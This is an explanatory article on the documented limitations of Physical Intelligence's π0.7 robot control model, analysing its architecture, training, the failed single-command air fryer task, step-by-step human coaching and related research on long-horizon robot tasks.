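# The documented limitations and failure cases of Physical Intelligence's π0.7 robot model

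## How π0.7 is built and prompted

π0.7 is an artificial intelligence model for controlling robots, which the American company Physical Intelligence presented on 16 April 2026. It takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements, and the same model can run several kinds of robot through jobs such as folding laundry, making espresso and peeling vegetables. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the company's technical paper, describe how the model works and how staff tested it. A web article, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), presents the same work to a wider audience. Both also record where the model broke down. When staff asked it in a single command to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a job for which the company had collected no demonstrations, the robot did part of the work and never finished. It did much better when a person gave it instructions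 one step at a time.

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). In October 2026 the company opened its latest models to outside developers. Its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), describes much the same routine across its early partners: collect demonstrations of the job, train the model on them, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. Commercial use in October thus still relied on new recordings for each job. π0.7's most ambitious claim would save that labour if it held up at scale.

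### The claim

Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 shows compositional generalization, meaning it can combine skills it learned separately to do a task absent from its training. The company explains this by analogy with language models. A model that can translate English into French and write JSON (a structured data format) can produce a French translation in JSON. Similarly, a robot that has learned to open drawers and pick up vegetables could combine those skills to load an air fryer.

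Physical Intelligence makes this claim more strongly in its paper, which reports "strong signs", than in its web article, which reports "early signs" and "first signs". The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the main outside report on the model, also uses "early signs". The failures are more consistent with "early" than with "strong".

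A second term, zero-shot, covers anything the robot does without training data for that task, or for that task on that robot. The air fryer task counts as zero-shot because the company had collected no demonstrations of it. Folding shirts on the UR5e, a heavy industrial arm, also counts because the company had plenty of folding data but none from that arm.

### From images to movements

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which means a model that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot movements. Google introduced the term in 2023 with a model called RT-2, and Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, gives a clear account of the loop it ran. The model received a camera image and a question, such as what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. It returned a row of numbers that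 set a target position, angle and grip for the robot's hand. The arm moved a few inches, the camera supplied a fresh image, and the cycle began again, perhaps dozens of times for one short task.

π0.7 keeps the loop but splits the work between two networks. The larger one, the backbone, started out as Gemma3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that had already learned from text and pictures. This head start is one reason a VLA may recognise an appliance that its robot has never handled.

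The smaller network, the action expert, has 860 million parameters. It takes the backbone's internal activations as input and produces movements in chunks of 50 steps. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk lasts one second. On the slower UR5e, it lasts two and a half seconds. The action expert uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them over five rounds into a plausible trajectory. This method suits movement because there are often several good ways to grasp an object, and an average of them might fail.

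The backbone receives up to four camera views, the robot's joint positions, and up to six past frames per camera, taken one second apart. So the model's visual memory covers about six seconds, while the kitchen tasks it had trouble with take up to five minutes.

π0.7 can also use an optional, separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues call a "lightweight world model". It draws pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. The generator started out as BAGEL, an off-the-shelf image model with 14 billion parameters. Despite being called lightweight, it is nearly three times the size of π0.7 itself.

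### The training objective

Training adjusts the model to satisfy one expression:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(A_i \mid O_i, C_i)$$

The training data consists of $N$ examples from recordings of robot runs, each starting at one moment in a run. In example $i$, $A_i$ is the chunk of movements that the robot made from that moment onward, $O_i$ is what it had observed over the preceding stretch of time, and $C_i$ is the prompt. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $\pi_{\theta}$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, on average, given the observations and the prompt. Flow matching does not yield exact probabilities, so the action expert optimises an approximation. The backbone learns to predict the same movements in a coded form, which gives it a steadier training signal, and corrections from the action expert are not passed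 back to it.

This is imitation learning, and no term in the expression rewards finishing a task. The model learns which second of movement tends to follow given images and a given prompt, so any ability to complete a long task must come from that. A model trained on clumsy recordings will also reproduce the clumsiness unless the prompt $C_i$ marks those recordings as clumsy, which is why the prompt is long.

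According to Ai and colleagues, the company's earlier models π0, π0.5 and π0.6 received only a short text description of the task as context. π0.7 differs from them less sharply than this suggests. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that π0.5 already generated its own subtask text before acting, and *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language input of π0.6 could include metadata.

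### The prompt, piece by piece

The prompt is everything π0.7 receives besides its observations. Ai and colleagues illustrate it with a robot peeling vegetables. The table shows their example and how often the training procedure removed each part.

| Part | Value in the example | How often training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | no rate published |
| Subtask instruction | pick up the peeler | 30% of the examples that had subgoal images |
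| Subgoal images | pictures of the desired scene | 75% of examples |
| Speed | 8000 | 15% together with all metadata, plus 5% on its own |
| Quality | 5 | the same |
| Mistake | false | the same |
| Control mode | joint | never |

The task text describes the whole job and stays the same throughout, while the subtask instruction describes the next step and changes as the robot works. For example, once the robot has the peeler, the subtask instruction might move on to the first carrot.

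Subgoal images show details that an instruction may leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle when opening a fridge door. The model accepts up to three of these images, one for each camera except the rear one. In training, a quarter of the real subgoal images came from the end of the current step and the rest from a random moment within the next four seconds. The team also included many images from the image generator in training, so that they would not be new to π0.7 when it ran on a robot.

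The episode metadata describes how a recorded run went, using three labels called speed, quality and mistake. Speed is the length of the run in timesteps, rounded to the nearest 500, so a lower number means a faster run. At 50 steps a second, 8000 steps is two minutes and forty seconds. Quality is a score from 1 to 5. The mistake label marks whether the robot made an error during a given stretch of the run, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong subtask. People assigned the quality scores and mistake labels.

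The control mode settles what the output numbers mean: target positions for the joints, as in the example, or target positions for the gripper.

The team removed parts of the prompt at random during training because a model that had always seen the full prompt would have little basis for acting when a part was missing. With random removal, the same model learns to act on many different combinations, and an operator can later leave out the images, for example, without retraining it. The team included subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples because they make the training problem much easier. When the model has a subgoal image, it only needs to work out which movement leads from the present picture to the next one.

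The published rates omit a figure relevant to the air fryer case. Ai and colleagues report that a quarter of training examples had subgoal images, and that the subtask text was missing from 30% of those, or 7.5% of all examples. They give no rate for the other three quarters, which is where a single command with no subtask text or image would fall. They write that the model can handle any subset of the prompt, but how often it was trained on this one is unknown.

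### What the model learned from

The core of the training data is demonstrations, which are recordings of people performing tasks by controlling a robot's arms directly (teleoperation). They cover many types of robot, with one or two arms, fixed or on wheels, in laboratories, mock homes and real homes.

Ai and colleagues also used data that a conventional recipe would leave out: failed demonstrations, successful ones full of mistakes, and a large stock of autonomous runs that the company had recorded while evaluating earlier models. Some of those runs came from π∗0.6, a version of π0.6 that the company had improved on individual tasks with reinforcement learning (practice with feedback on success). By imitating them, π0.7 could pick up the specialists' skill without its own reinforcement learning. The metadata makes this mixture usable, since the model can learn from a bad run that is labeled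 as bad.

The remaining material includes corrections people made while a model was controlling the robot, open-source robot datasets, first-person video of humans doing tasks, and web data, such as questions about images and exercises in locating objects. The paper doesn't say how much of each kind was used, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

The team excluded autonomous runs from the training data if they came from evaluations meant to test generalization. This sensibly prevents the model from training on its own attempts at the test tasks, but the exclusion does not apply to similar scenes in human video or outside datasets.

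### One control cycle

Before the robot moves, an operator sets the parts of the prompt that will not change. Quality is always 5 and mistake is always false. Speed goes to the 15th percentile of recorded lengths for the task, which asks for a run faster than about 85% of the recordings. (Ai and colleagues do not explain what value stands in when a task has no recordings.) Take the air fryer job as the example. The cycle then runs like this:

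1. The task text is fixed: load a sweet potato into the air fryer. A subtask instruction arrives, such as "open the air fryer".
2. If the run uses subgoal images, the image generator takes the current camera views, the subtask instruction and the metadata, and draws the scene as it should look once the step is done. This takes about 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors.
3. π0.7 combines the observations with the whole prompt and outputs 50 steps of movement. One processor does this in 127 milliseconds at worst.
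4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of those steps, which is a third to half a second of motion on most of the machines, and π0.7 computes a new chunk from fresh images.
5. When the subtask instruction changes, or after four seconds, the generator draws new pictures. The robot does not wait for them; it keeps moving on the latest ones available.

Much of what the published failures mean turns on the first of these steps, and on where the subtask instruction comes from.

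In coaching, a person watches the robot and names each step in turn, deciding the order of the steps and when to move on. Coaching predates π0.7. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) lists recordings of people talking a robot through complex tasks among that model's training data.

Subtask instructions can also come from a high-level policy, a model that writes them in place of a person. Physical Intelligence builds this policy on the same architecture as π0.7 and, for a new task, can train it on instructions that human coaches gave earlier. The policy receives the robot's observations, the task text and the list of past subtask instructions, which may reach back well beyond six seconds.

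The prompt can also leave out the subtask text. Ai and colleagues allow for this when they describe the prompt, although the run-time procedure they list starts from a subtask provided by either a policy or a coach. Without subtask text, the network that chooses the next second of movement must also do any planning, using a few seconds of images to track progress on the job. In π0.5, by contrast, the same network first put the next step into words and then acted on those words.

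The image generator also receives the subtask instruction. When a run uses both coaching and subgoal images, the coach's words affect the images, so the two aids are not independent.

### How the tests were scored

Ai and colleagues report two main measures, which can give conflicting results. Task progress is the share of a task's scoring points that the robot earned. Success rate is the share of attempts that met the full success criterion. For the π∗0.6 experiments, Amin and colleagues derived success rate from human raters' judgements.

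The air fryer task is scored out of four, with one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the fryer. If a robot does everything except close the fryer in all ten attempts, its task progress is 75%. Its success rate is zero if success requires full marks, the rule Ai and colleagues state for shirt folding. If it instead completes five attempts and scores nothing in the other five, its task progress falls to 50% and its success rate rises to 50%.

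## New long tasks from a single command

Physical Intelligence's clearest report of failure is the air fryer attempt, where the full instruction was "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". In the web article, Ai and colleagues say the robot made "a reasonable attempt", doing part of the task after a few false starts.

The article's text does not name the stages the robot completed, and the company gives no score for the attempt. If "part of the task" means at least one whole stage, the robot earned one to three of the rubric's four points, or 25% to 75% task progress. The robot must pick up the potato and open the fryer before it can put the potato inside, so a three-point run almost certainly ends with the potato in the fryer and the fryer still open. A one-point run could end with the robot only holding the potato.

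The rubric is lenient. It takes no points away for missed grasps or lost time, so the false starts would not have lowered the score. It also stops at closing the fryer. Ai and colleagues describe the job in their paper as cooking the potato, but no point depends on switching the appliance on. (Their rubric for toasting a bagel does include turning the oven's knob.)

### Three accounts of the failure

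In the technical paper, Ai and colleagues write that simply asking the model to do an unseen long task, such as cooking a sweet potato, "would not work" because these tasks are too complex, "requiring up to 5 minutes of interaction with multiple stages". The Decoder also reports that the model fails without guidance.

These accounts are compatible because the robot made some progress, which fits "a reasonable attempt", but did not succeed, which fits "would not work" and "fails". The article is the best source on what the robot did because it includes a video of an actual run. However, the company chose that video and does not say how many other attempts there were or whether this one was typical. The paper's statement covers a whole class of tasks but gives no number of attempts, and the word "would" leaves it unclear whether staff tried the other long kitchen tasks this way or only expected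 them to fail. The Decoder reports no test of its own, and its summary gets the outcome right but omits the partial progress.

One video is weak evidence of how often a robot fails, because results can vary a lot between attempts at the same task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another robot system succeeded at least once on 88 tasks, but succeeded in all ten evaluated runs on only 11 of them. The π0.7 paper's general statement is therefore better evidence than the video of how often π0.7 fails, even though it gives no count.

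### Both new and long

π0.7 did complete other tasks from a single command, and they help to locate the problem.

In some new but short tasks, the robot pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a rice cooker, wiped objects such as a ruler and headphones with a cloth, and spun a desk fan and a set of gears. The company had collected no robot data specifically for any of these tasks. Ai and colleagues chart the success rates of π0.5, π0.6, π0.7 and π0.7 (GC), which is π0.7 run with generated subgoal images. The bars have no printed values, so the firmest result is the text's statement that the model "can work well completely out of the box" on some short tasks. Adding the images made little difference. The paper's appendix has scoring rules for the plunger and rice tasks but none for wiping or spinning, so it is unclear what counted as success in those two.

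These short tasks seem to have worked because the training data was so varied. Physical Intelligence trained one version of the model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse than the second on every short task tested. Ai and colleagues report no such comparison for the long kitchen tasks, so it is unclear whether more variety would help there too.

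Other tasks were long but familiar. Told to "take out the trash", π0.7 got the can out from under the sink, removed the old bag, fitted a new one, and put the can back. The rubric for this task has twelve points, three times as many as the air fryer's. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 came close to matching a version of π0.6 that the company had trained specially for the task. Their chart of the results shows task progress, not success rate.

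| Task | Task-specific robot data collected | Scoring points | Reported result from a single command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a French press plunger | no | 1 | works; success rate charted without a printed value |
| Scoop rice into a rice cooker | no | 3 | works; success rate charted without a printed value |
| Load a sweet potato into an air fryer | no | 4 | partly done, not finished |
| Take out the trash | yes | 12 | full task done; task progress charted without a printed value |

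The reported failure is on a task that was both new and long, but "long" is loosely defined. Scooping rice has three scoring points and counts as short, while loading the air fryer has four and unloading it has only two, yet both count as long. Ai and colleagues mention minutes and stages but set no cutoff for either. Rice scooping is also among the tasks that staff later coached, which may mean that a single command had left room for improvement.

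Duration alone doesn't explain the failure either. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that it said enabled complex tasks of more than ten minutes, twice the upper limit Ai and colleagues give for the kitchen tasks. π0.7 uses that system's video encoder. But a VLA can still be unreliable on long tasks it was trained on. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested another VLA, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, on 16 simulated multi-stage household tasks that its training had covered. It succeeded in at least 12 of 20 attempts on only four of them.

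One likely difference between the trash and the air fryer is that the training data included recordings of the whole trash job. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* argues that this matters because each operation depends on the physical state left by earlier ones. It recommends training on recordings of entire long tasks over having a scheduler assemble steps learned separately. For example, a person demonstrating the trash job puts the can down where there is room to pull the bag out, and a model that imitates the recording can learn that placement along with the movements. π0.7 had at best seen pieces of the air fryer task. If the argument is right, a robot may have learned every skill that a new task needs and still fail at the transitions between them.

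A test of reversed sorting fits this explanation. Staff asked the robot to put trash in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the trash, the opposite of what it had seen in training. π0.7 did far better than its predecessors at sorting the twelve objects. The job was new and had many steps, but the steps hardly depended on each other. Each object needed one more pick and place, and the objects still on the table showed what remained to be done. Ai and colleagues do not make clear whether the robot also received subtask instructions in this test, so the result is only suggestive.

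### Possible causes

"Too complex" describes the task and does not identify what went wrong. Research on similar models suggests more specific causes.

One is choosing the wrong next step, because the current camera view often does not contain enough information to determine it. For instance, the robot should open a closed air fryer if the potato has not gone in yet, but leave it shut if it has. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how a model that makes poor use of its history may skip stages, repeat completed actions, or carry on after a failure it did not detect. It proposes keeping a running written record of what the robot has done, which a separate model updates and uses to specify the next step.

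*Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) offers some evidence that naming the next step helps. It presents WALL-OSS, a model that generates a subtask instruction and then acts on it. WALL-OSS clearly outperformed Physical Intelligence's π0 at setting a table and tidying a bedroom, even though only 1% of its training data had subtask labels. The two models also differ in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

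Physical Intelligence's goals for future models also suggest that π0.7 is weak at planning. In the web article, Ai and colleagues hope that future models will "think through" possible ways to do an unseen task, then revise the plan after seeing the outcome. The Decoder points out that π0.7 does not yet do this on its own.

The robot may also fail to detect that it has finished a step. *SeqVLA* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in π0, which it says has no internal signal for when a subtask is complete. Models like this may move on too early, keep working on a finished step, or carry an early mistake into later ones. Yang and colleagues added a small classifier that estimates whether the robot should continue the current step. When the estimate fell below 0.2, the robot stopped, returned to its starting pose and received the next instruction. With a threshold of 0.1 the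 robot rarely stopped, and with thresholds above 0.2 it often stopped too soon.

They tested the system on packing a salad, which takes seven steps, and packing candy, where some steps repeat. The best version made no sequencing errors. However, it followed instructions one at a time in a set order, while the ordinary π0 had to learn the order from recordings of the whole task. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of detecting when a step is over from the benefit of being given the next step.

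π0.7 is several versions newer than π0 and may be better at this. Ai and colleagues tested it on trained tasks that require memory, such as putting exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder. It did about as well as, or better than, models the company had specialised for such tasks. So π0.7 can keep track of its progress in at least some jobs it has trained on. Whether it can do so in an unfamiliar job is a separate matter, and the paper includes no test of it.

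### How errors add up

Even a robot that always chooses the right step can fail because small errors accumulate. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

The company's published example of a coached air fryer run has five instructions, so $n = 5$ is a reasonable choice. If each step works 90% of the time, the robot finishes 59% of its attempts, and at 80% it finishes 33%. To finish 90% of attempts, each step would need to work about 98% of the time. These values of $p$ are assumptions, since Ai and colleagues publish no success rates for individual steps.

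The assumption that one failure ruins the task doesn't hold if the robot can retry. If it succeeds on 80% of tries and can always try a failed step once more with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and it finishes five steps 82% of the time. The false starts in the air fryer attempt suggest that the robot retried some actions, so the simple formula may be too pessimistic.

It may also be too optimistic, because the steps are not independent. If the robot leaves the fryer half open, putting the potato in becomes harder. If it drops the potato on the floor, it may not get a second try. If a grasp fails because the handle has an unfamiliar shape, the next try may fail for the same reason.

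The formula also gives some reason to doubt that accumulated errors were the whole problem. If each step worked 80% to 90% of the time, the robot would finish between a third and three fifths of its attempts, and "would not work" would be an odd description of that. Finishing only one attempt in twenty would imply a success rate of about 55% per step. Movements that unreliable are hard to reconcile with the company's report that the robot did much better once a person named each step. Choosing and timing the steps therefore seem to be a larger part of the problem than carrying them out. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on two company statements that include no numbers.

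### The missing baseline

The company has not published a baseline for the single command, which would test that conclusion. Ai and colleagues chart task progress for π0.5, π0.6, π0.7 and π0.7 (GC) on three long kitchen tasks: loading the air fryer, unloading it, and toasting a bagel. All four were coached, so the chart has no result for π0.7 working from a single command. Another chart compares coaching with a high-level policy trained on the coaches' instructions, and it also omits the single command.

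The only published description of the gap between coached and uncoached runs is that the robot performs the task "much more effectively" with coaching. Even if every coached run had received a full score, the improvement over the attempt in the video could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percentage points of task progress. The improvement in success rate could be larger.

A record of where each run stopped would help too. Wang and colleagues divided each of their simulated tasks into ordered stages and recorded the first stage that the robot did not complete. Shifting the camera angle and slightly blurring the images each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. But of the runs that failed because of the change, 19.0% stopped at the first stage with the shifted camera, compared with 36.4% with the blur. The success rate alone does not distinguish a robot that never opens the air fryer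 from one that only fails to close it. Wang and colleagues caution that the first incomplete stage does not show when the failure began, since an earlier mistake may have caused it.

It is also unclear what prompt π0.7 received during the failed attempt. The phrase "only a zero-shot prompt" in the video's caption rules out a coach but does not clearly rule out a high-level policy. The model may have received only the human's single command, or a general high-level policy may have been turning that command into steps.

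The meaning of the failure depends on whether a policy was running. If none was, π0.7 had to do its own planning, and a general planner might have fixed the problem. If one was, the robot already had a planner, which either gave poor instructions for an unfamiliar task or gave good ones that π0.7 could not carry out. The trash result is ambiguous in the same way. A person gave only a coarse instruction, but a policy trained on this very job may have filled in the steps.

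According to the web article, fine-tuning a high-level policy on the coaches' instructions ended up "significantly improving fully autonomous execution", but the company reports no figure for the earlier performance. Repeating the air fryer task under three conditions (with no subtask instructions, with the general policy, and with a coach) and scoring every run on the same rubric would show how much of the failure was due to planning.

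## What step-by-step coaching supplied

With a coach, the robot finished the air fryer task that it had only partly completed on its own. Ai and colleagues show one such run and give the coach's five instructions. The table lists them in order, with what each one specified and what it left unspecified. This division is an inference from the instructions' wording and from how π0.7's control loop works.

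| Instruction | Settled by the person | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| "grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand" | start with the fryer; hold it by the handle; use the left arm | finding the handle, the angle of approach, the grip |
| "open the air fryer with the left hand" | the grip is good enough to pull on | the path of the pull and how far to open |
| "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand" | the fryer is open far enough; use the free arm | finding the potato, where to grip it, the lift |
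| "put the sweet potato into the air fryer" | the hold on the potato is secure | finding the opening, the path, when to let go |
| "close the air fryer" | the potato is inside and the job can end | which arm to use, where to push |

Choosing which hand to use for each step is a small piece of planning. Using the left gripper for the handle leaves the right one free for the potato, so the robot never has to put the potato down or pass it between arms. The last two instructions don't specify a hand, but the right gripper was already holding the potato, so closing the fryer was the only step that left the choice of arm open.

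Each instruction also conveys what has already happened, so the coach serves as the robot's long-term memory as well as its planner. "Close the air fryer" is the right next step only if the potato is inside, and the coach knows it is, having watched the whole run. The robot's cameras may not have a clear view into the basket, and images of the potato going in drop out of the model's memory after about six seconds.

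The coach also decides when to move to the next step. An instruction stays in the prompt until another replaces it, and the published control loop includes no signal from π0.7 that a step is finished. If the gripper slips off the handle, the coach can wait, and the model may try again under the same instruction because it computes new movements two or three times a second. The coach could also repeat or reword the instruction. Ai and colleagues don't report how often coaches repeated or reworded instructions, so it is unclear how much of the error recovery the model did on its own.

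The robot did not finish the job without the coach's five sentences, although π0.7 made nearly all the decisions. A five-minute run, the upper limit for these kitchen tasks, contains 15,000 movement steps on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second, and π0.7 computes them in 600 to 1,000 rounds. The number of decisions is therefore a poor measure of what the model and the coach each contributed.

In the web article, Ai and colleagues compare coaching to commands that could guide a person using an appliance for the first time. The comparison is only partly apt, because a person could work out most of what the coach supplied in the air fryer run alone. A first-time user might need to be told which button sets the temperature, but not that the fryer has to be open before the potato goes in, or which hand to use.

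The comparison fits the bagel task better. One published instruction for that task is to grasp and turn the bottom right knob of the toaster oven with the right gripper. A newcomer might well have to ask which knob starts the toasting, since that depends on the appliance. The published bagel instructions are clearly a selection, because they skip two required steps, putting the bagel in and taking the toast out. The five air fryer instructions cover the whole job, but they too may omit repeats and corrections.

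### Coaching the older models

Ai and colleagues tested whether any competent robot model could do the rest if a coach did the planning. They coached two older models, π0.5 and π0.6, through the same three kitchen tasks as π0.7, and also ran π0.7 (GC), the version with generated subgoal images. None of the models had trained on robot recordings of these tasks.

| Coached task | What earns a point | Value of one point |
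|---|---|---|
| Loading an air fryer | opening it; picking up the sweet potato; putting it in; closing the fryer | 25% |
| Unloading an air fryer | getting all eight fake fries out; getting all of them onto a plate | 50% |
| Toasting a bagel | opening the oven; inserting the bagel; closing the oven; turning the knob; fetching a plate; retrieving the toast; putting it on the plate | about 14% |

The chart of results has no printed values, but Ai and colleagues describe the ranking clearly. The older models did very poorly, π0.7 did much better, and π0.7 (GC) did better still. So the instructions alone do not explain the success. π0.5's poor result is stronger evidence of this because that model had trained on recordings of people talking a robot through complex tasks.

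The Decoder reports that the model succeeds at the air fryer task with coaching, and the published example supports this for at least one run. The success rate is unknown because the chart shows only average task progress. Ai and colleagues also do not give the number of runs behind each bar.

The scoring also makes the size of the gap hard to judge. An unloading run can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. A robot that pulls out the basket and then stalls may get the same zero as one that never touches the fryer, so "very poor" could include some useful movement. The bagel task is scored more leniently, since just opening the oven earns a point.

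Live coaching is also harder to standardise than a written prompt, because the coach reacts to what the robot does. When an older model reaches for the wrong object, one coach may rephrase the instruction and another may give up. Ai and colleagues describe no script and no rule for when to stop, and they do not report whether the coaches knew which model they were instructing. A coach who expected more of π0.7 might have tried harder with it, which could have widened the gap between very poor and good performance but is unlikely to explain all of it.

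### How well π0.7 follows instructions

Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to the older models' general inability to follow the coach's commands well enough. They measured language following more directly in two other experiments.

The larger test took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. It had 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions leading to a goal, which is much like coaching. The robot had to tidy and rearrange things, use furniture and clean up spills. Only the rooms were certain to be new. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is too broad for them to tell how novel the instructions were.

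The score in this experiment was the percentage of all instructions that the robot followed correctly. π0.7 did far better than π0.5 and π0.6. The paper reports "high absolute success rates" for it but again prints no number.

A model can follow most instructions and still fail to complete many scenarios, because misses add up over a scenario just as failed steps do. If it followed each instruction 90% of the time and misses were independent, it would get through only 53% of six-instruction scenarios without a miss. Coaching may also help because the coach can repeat an instruction that the robot missed.

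The other experiment tested how well the robot followed differently worded instructions to pick up and rearrange objects on an office desk. Standard instructions, such as "pick up the spoon" or "put the spoon to the left of the fork", resembled the training data. Complex ones, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", described an object indirectly. For "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", the model has to compare the plates to identify the fruit. All the models succeeded on the standard instructions. On the complex ones, π0.7 did significantly better than the older models, and subgoal images improved its results further.

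This result complicates the company's explanation. π0.5 and π0.6 could pick up a spoon on request, but they did very poorly when a coach took them through the air fryer task, even though instructions such as "close the air fryer" are as plain as the standard ones. Trouble understanding the instructions is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason. Moving spoons and grapes only requires picking them up and putting them down, which robots practise in a great many recordings, whereas opening an unfamiliar fryer requires the model to adapt a movement from other appliances. π0.7 may have done better under coaching partly because it had more physical skills to draw on.

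It is hard to tell whether an older model misunderstood an instruction or lacked the skill to follow it, because a robot can only show understanding by moving. Recording where the gripper goes first could help distinguish the two. A model that reaches for the fryer's handle and fumbles has understood the instruction but lacks the skill. If it reaches for the potato instead, it has probably not connected the words to the right object. Ai and colleagues publish only overall task progress for the coached runs, which combines both kinds of failure.

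Handling complex wording may have mattered more for the bagel task. "Bottom right" identifies a knob by its position, much as "the fruit on the largest plate" identifies a piece of fruit. The older models could have failed at that step because they misunderstood the wording, but that would not explain their trouble with the air fryer.

### Earlier work on spoken corrections

Coaching grew out of research on correcting robots by voice. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented OLAF, a system that lets ordinary users correct a robot verbally, for instance by telling it to move closer to the cup. OLAF uses a large language model to learn from these corrections and updates the robot's control policy to avoid repeating the mistake. The policy's success rate improved by 20% on average.

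Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built a system in which the words also take effect at once. Its high-level policy passes instructions to a low-level policy, which turns them into movements. A person can interrupt at any time. The instruction $\ell_t$ that reaches the low-level policy at time $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \ell^{\text{user}} & \text{if the person intervenes} \\ \ell^{\text{H}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

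where $\ell^{\text{user}}$ is the person's command and $\ell^{\text{H}}$ is the high-level policy's choice.

In tests on packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning gummies off a plate, live verbal corrections raised performance from 15% to 50%. The same low-level policy moved the arms with and without the corrections, so the improvement came from the words. Performance reached only 50% even with a person free to step in at any moment, so words probably cannot fix some of the failures.

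Shi and colleagues trained their robot on corrections as well as tasks. They ran the partly trained system, noted what an operator wanted to tell it when it went wrong, and recorded demonstrations of the right responses. π0.7 had no recordings made for the air fryer task, so its coached runs are a harder test of generalization.

The two projects also treat mistakes in the training data differently. Shi and colleagues had operators press one foot pedal when narrating a new instruction and another when narrating a correction. This let the researchers discard the stretch of recording just before each correction, which probably contained an error. π0.7's training data includes such material, labeled as a mistake.

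Physical Intelligence took up the approach in February 2025 with *Hi Robot* (2025). One model works out the next step from an open-ended request, and the robot then carries it out. The system also took into account feedback that people gave during the task, such as "that's not trash". The company tested it on three kinds of robot, with jobs such as clearing messy tables and making sandwiches.

In the coached π0.7 runs, the person replaces the inner voice entirely, so every instruction is $\ell^{\text{user}}$ in the formula above.

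### How detailed the help had to be

One instruction for the whole air fryer task was not enough in the attempt the company showed. Five instructions, three of which named a hand, were enough at least once. Ai and colleagues did not vary the wording or the level of detail, so the minimum help needed could lie anywhere between the two.

In the text of their paper, Ai and colleagues quote shorter coaching instructions, such as "open the air fryer", that don't mention a hand or a handle. Perhaps coaches used different wordings in different runs and the shorter ones also worked, or perhaps the team abbreviated the instructions for the paper.

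In the published examples, the coaching did not have to be very detailed. Shi and colleagues' users could adjust the movement itself with commands such as "move the sponge a little lower". The published π0.7 instructions name only an object, an action and sometimes a hand, and leave the movement to the model.

The coaching instructions are about as detailed as the labels in the training data. Ai and colleagues divided recordings into segments and labelled each one with a short description, such as "push the open button on the microwave" or "pick up the plate of food in the microwave". Each coaching instruction therefore covers a stretch of movement similar in length to those the model learned from, which is probably why this level of detail works. If so, broader or much finer instructions might work less well, though nobody has published a test of this on π0.7.

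It may also matter who does the coaching, and Ai and colleagues do not identify the coaches. Staff who had labelled recordings or operated the robots would have known better than an ordinary user what phrasing the model was trained on. The experiment with indirect descriptions is somewhat encouraging, because π0.7 handled unusual wording better than its predecessors did. But the actions in that experiment were simple, and a user talking a robot through a new appliance would often combine unusual wording with an unfamiliar action.

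How much help π0.7 needs also depends on how familiar the job is. A single command was enough for the trash job, which π0.7 had trained on. A coach would presumably need to say more about an appliance that works differently from those in the training data than about one that resembles them.

Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that language generally leaves a task under-specified. He suggests that the ideal specification might be a single demonstration on the same robot, because it shows exactly how to move at each instant. "Grasp the handle" works if the model already has a suitable grasp. If the handle had a hidden catch that the gripper must squeeze at a certain angle, a coach might talk for a long time without success, while a demonstration would show the movement directly. On this view, coaching is best at putting the model's existing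 skills in order and weak at teaching new ones. The air fryer run fits this view, since the coach mainly contributed order and timing.

### An experiment on the amount of help

As of late October 2026, Physical Intelligence listed no later study of coaching among its publications. An experiment could measure the value of each kind of help by adding them one at a time while keeping the model, the kitchen and the starting positions the same.

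| Condition | Order of steps | Timing | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | model | model | model |
| All five steps written into the task text at the start | person | model | model |
| Steps given one at a time on a fixed timer | person | timer | model |
| Person gives the next scripted step when the last one is done | person | person | model |
| Free coaching | person | person | person and model |

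If listing the steps at the start were enough, the robot's main problem would be knowing their order. If it improved only when a person decided when to move on, its main problem would be telling when a step is finished. The gap between scripted and free coaching would show how much corrections matter. However, π0.7 may rarely have seen a list of steps in its task text, so a poor result with the list could come from the unusual prompt.

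To test the effect of wording, the person could give the scripted steps in two sets of runs, naming which hand to use in only one set. If the robot did equally well in both, that would show the model can choose the hand itself. The team could also merge steps, for example into "open the air fryer" and "put the sweet potato in and close it", to find where the robot begins to fail.

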